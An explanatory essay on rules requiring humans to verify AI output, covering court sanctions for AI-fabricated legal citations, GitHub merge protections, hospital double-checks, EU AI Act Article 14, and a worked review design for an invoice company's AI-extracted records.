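The court can act on its own initiative or at the other side's request, and it can punish the lawyer who signed, the client, or both. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, lists waiver of the affected issue as a possible penalty, which means the party loses that argument. The court can also strike the document, dismiss the appeal, affirm the decision under appeal, impose fines or order payment of the opponent's legal fees. РАПСИ also lists disciplinary proceedings, which can end in a reprimand, suspension or loss of the right to practise before the court.

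Connecticut's state judges adopted a broader requirement in June 2026. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that lawyers and people representing themselves must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. The judges threatened sanctions that could end a case. Evidence is harder to verify than citations because no public database lists genuine photographs or transcripts the way legal databases list decisions.

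Pennsylvania may also require court filers to verify AI-generated content. An advisory committee proposed that filers "thoroughly review" this content and certify that they have done so, with penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The public had until 24 November 2026 to comment, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026).

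### Whether existing duties are enough

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, had earlier considered requiring a certificate. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduced the proposed Rule 32.3. The rule would have required filers to tick one of two boxes, certifying either that they had used no generative AI or that all generated text had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". The court dropped the plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules already dealt with the problem.

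The lawyers had a good argument. In federal trial courts, Rule 11 already treats a signature on a filing as a statement that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. Appeals courts have their own powers to impose sanctions. In December 2025, a year before its new rule, the Tenth Circuit (2025) ruled against a man named Moore and, in the alternative, dismissed his appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. Two months later, it made a lawyer pay $1,000 over a filing that cited seven cases the judges could not find (Denver Gazette, 2026). The judges worked out that AI was the likely cause without a certificate.

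The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, accepts that lawyers already have a duty to check their filings. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), he replied that the court keeps receiving AI-assisted filings that breach it. The proposed rule also added waiver of an issue and removal of a document to the existing penalties, so that judges can respond to one bad argument without ending the whole appeal. It also provides a reminder of the duty at the time of signing.

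A court's certification rule can remind lawyers to check their citations, but the reminder can fail. *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research USA* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, concerned false citations across 11 pleadings. The judge found that they breached both Rule 11 and the court's existing guidelines on AI disclosure and certification. One case can't show how often certification fails, though, because court records don't include the times when a lawyer reads the certificate, checks the brief and deletes a fake case.

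Other objections concern burden and scope. One litigant argued that a standing order, apparently the Colorado one, compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment and encroached on protected legal work. The court called the arguments meritless, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving a wider federal effort to write AI rules because of the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. For citations, a court could avoid the definition problem by requiring the same certificate with every filing, since a cited decision should exist and support the argument no matter who or what found it.

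In several disciplinary cases, signing a brief was separate from checking it. The Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months after they admitted they had not vetted citations from unlicensed brief writers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. The title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) suggests that delegating the check to trained staff may not be enough either. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer took responsibility for a brief with fake authorities but said it had arrived at the last minute, apparently leaving too little time to check it. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken professional rules and issued $3,000 sanctions against the other two, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

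Courts could have their filing systems check that cited cases exist instead of relying on a lawyer's signature. The system could look up each citation and hold any brief with one it can't find until the filer supplies a copy of the decision. An invented case would then no longer get through just because a tired lawyer signed the brief. Unpublished and very recent decisions would cause some false alarms, and someone would still have to read the cases.

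### More recorded cases, fewer new ones

Hobbs and Hinson report that by 12 November 2026, a database run by the French data consultant Damien Charlotin listed 2,292 court cases with AI-fabricated or suspect content, from more than 40 countries. But according to Henderson, Charlotin found fewer such cases this year and attributes the decrease to greater awareness and better models.

Both can be true because 2,292 is a running total and the decrease is in new cases. Suppose a database starts the year with 1,000 cases and adds 150 in the first quarter, 120 in the second and 90 in the third. New cases per quarter have fallen by 40%, but the total has risen to 1,360. The total can fall only if someone deletes entries.

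Both numbers are counts, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of AI-assisted filings. If such filings doubled while new cases fell by a quarter, the rate per filing would have dropped by more than 60%. Both counts also depend on a judge or opponent noticing the problem, and they lag behind events, as with the Delaware brief, which dates from the year before the sanctions. Better models might also cite real decisions that don't support the argument instead of inventing decisions. Those errors are harder to spot, so the counts could fall faster than the number of bad citations.

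The Tenth Circuit's rule can't have caused this year's fall in new cases, because it isn't yet in force. Any fall next year will also be hard to attribute to the rule, unless new cases drop further there than in comparable courts that don't require a certificate.

### Required tests and reviews in software

Software teams routinely use technical blocks. A developer works on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then asks to merge the changes into the shared version. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, a project's owners can protect the shared version so that a merge works like this:

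1. The developer, or a coding agent, proposes a change.
2. A server runs the required tests on that exact version of the code and records the results.
3. One or more other people approve the change. The author's own approval doesn't count.
4. If the author adds new code, the server repeats the tests, and the project can cancel earlier approvals.
5. GitHub enables the merge once every condition holds.

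The fourth step is easy to overlook but worth copying because it ties the check to the version people will use. If someone at the invoice company edits the amount after a review, that review should no longer count.

The settings leave gaps. Cancelling old approvals is optional, and administrators can bypass the conditions unless the owners also forbid that. If a condition in the test script skips a required job, GitHub reports the job as a success, so a mistake in the script can switch off a test while the page still shows a pass. An organisation should occasionally submit a change that ought to fail and confirm that GitHub blocks it.

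Even a block without gaps depends on the quality of the checks behind it. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, for example, missed most of the defects that the supplied tests had let through. An approval also looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the code or five seconds. If a coding agent proposes a change from its own account and the developer who directed it approves, the log may show an author and a reviewer when only one person was involved. A project that wants two people involved should not count that developer's approval toward the required number.

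### Double-checking in medicine

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient gets them. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed double-check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, such as "this is 5 milligrams, agreed?"

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues tested what a policy of required checks achieves. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of them. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors.

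| What the nurses did when policy required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or no double-check | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses nominally complied with the double-checking requirement over 93% of the time, but double-checking had no significant association with errors on the doses that required it (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Nobody assigned the checks at random, so this may reflect either more careful checking or when nurses chose to check. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

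These results are evidence against requiring a second signature, but they include only 36 independent checks, too few to judge whether a second opinion helps. A small randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018) is more encouraging. Only 54% of nurses working alone noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with all of those working in pairs. For a wrong weight-based dose, the figures were 9% and 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. Koyama and colleagues' 2020 systematic review of 13 studies found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

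A mandate can fairly easily get a second person to take part, but it is much harder to make sure they reach their answer independently. This is easier in software than on a hospital ward, because software can hide the first person's answer until the second has entered one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. It mainly requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

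Article 14 requires that people be able to overrule a high-risk system, but for most such systems it doesn't require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Because the two checks must be separate, the primed check that the nurses used would not qualify.

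The Act as adopted in 2024 set start dates of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 already applies to the listed uses under the original timetable, but not yet under the postponed one. An organisation should check the date in the Act's current consolidated text before making plans. Reading supplier invoices isn't on the high-risk list, so the invoice company would need its own reasons for requiring verification.

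### A required step for the invoice company

The company can build its step around the payment software, which no invoice can avoid. Each week's records divide into groups that need different treatment:

- The 725 records that the second model flags and the 135 lowest-scoring unflagged ones each need a recorded review before payment.
- The 20 largest invoices, and any invoice with a new bank account, need two people. For the 20 largest, that takes 40 reviews.
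- A random 100 of the remaining 9,120 or so need a review before the software releases any of that group.

That adds up to 1,000 reviews if new bank accounts appear only on the largest invoices. The second model's flags and the confidence scores determine which invoices are reviewed, so reviewers can't pick the easy ones.

The reviewer types the supplier, date, amount and bank account from the scan before seeing the AI's record. Typed values are much better evidence of a check than a tick, because someone has to look them up. The software also stores the reviewer's name, the start and finish times, why it selected the record, and the versions of both models. If anyone edits the record later, the review no longer counts. For two-person invoices, each reviewer types the values without seeing the other's.

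**Overrides.** Some invoices will have to be paid before they are reviewed, and if the company doesn't allow for this, people will end up sharing passwords to get around the rule. The financial controller can release an unreviewed record, but the payments team can't, because it answers for late payments. The controller must release records one at a time, give a reason for each, and release no more than 20 a week. Reviewers still check each one within a week after payment. Nobody can override the rule for new bank accounts, where a mistake may be impossible to reverse.

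Suppose a popular accounting package changes its invoice layout and the second model starts flagging 1,200 records a week. After the 40 reviews for large invoices and the 100 random checks, reviewers have time for 860. The backlog grows by at least 340 records a week and passes 1,000 after three weeks. The software must never release a record because it has waited too long, since that would remove the check just when the AI system was performing poorly. Reviewers should take the records with the most at stake first, allowing for due dates. If any record waits more than five working days, the operations manager has to add reviewers or stop sending that layout through the AI system. Meanwhile, the number of random checks should stay at 100 a week, and the threshold should stay fixed because a manager could otherwise adjust it to make the queue look manageable.

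In a normal week, about 2.5% of the records in the unreviewed group are wrong. Suppose the company decides that 6% would be unacceptable. It could stop automatic payments if reviewers find at least 7 errors in one week's 100 random checks (7%), or at least 17 in four weeks' 400 checks (4.25%).

| Chance of halting if the true error rate is | 2.5% | 6% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more errors in 100 checks | 1.3% | 39% | 88% |
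| 17 or more errors in 400 checks | 2.5% | 95% | nearly 100% |

The one-week limit catches a sudden collapse, and the four-week limit catches a moderate but persistent rise. If the company applies the first every week and the second every four weeks, it will halt the process needlessly about once a year. A single payment to the wrong bank account should also halt the process, whatever the rate.

These chances apply only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch 70% and the true error rate is 6%, the one-week limit would halt the process only about one time in eight. The company should therefore set its limits from the error rates its reviewers report in normal weeks.

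Reviewers do the 100 random checks first, so any halt comes before the 9,000 or so unreviewed payments go out. The checks take 10 hours at 6 minutes each. Someone then looks for a shared cause among the errors. To restart after a halt, the company needs a fix, a fresh sample from the corrected records, and the agreement of both the controller and whoever runs the AI system. Drawing new samples from the same uncorrected batch until one passes would defeat the rule.

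### Deadline pressure and bulk approval

Suppose 300 flagged invoices are still waiting on Friday afternoon, suppliers expect their money that day, and reviewing the invoices would take 30 hours. If the company relied on a signed statement that the review had been done, somebody would probably sign it anyway. If the system blocks unreviewed invoices, the payments team can't release them, and the controller can release only 20.

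The cap of 20 overrides will sometimes cost the company money. About 34% of flagged records are wrong, and a wrong one takes an hour to correct later, so paying a flagged record without review adds about 21 minutes of work on average. If paying late would do more harm than that, through penalties or an angry supplier, the override is the better choice. I'd still keep the cap, because a week that needs 300 overrides is a sign of too few reviewers, and it's better to learn that from late payments than from the accounts a year later. Sorting the queue partly by due date should make such Fridays rare.

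Reviewers may also try to approve the whole queue at once. The software shouldn't have a "select all" button, and requiring reviewers to type the values slows blind approval. If someone still approves 300 records in two hours, the log will show an average of 24 seconds per record. Planted errors are a second way to detect blind approval, since a reviewer who normally catches 80% of them would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 times.

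A reviewer who gives the scans to a chatbot and pastes in its answers is harder to detect. The values come from the right document, the reviewer can make the timing look normal, and the chatbot will probably catch a planted wrong digit. The company would be paying for a human review but getting one from a third model, which may well mistake the delivery date for the invoice date as the first two did. The best errors to plant for detecting these reviewers are therefore past mistakes that several models made and a person caught.
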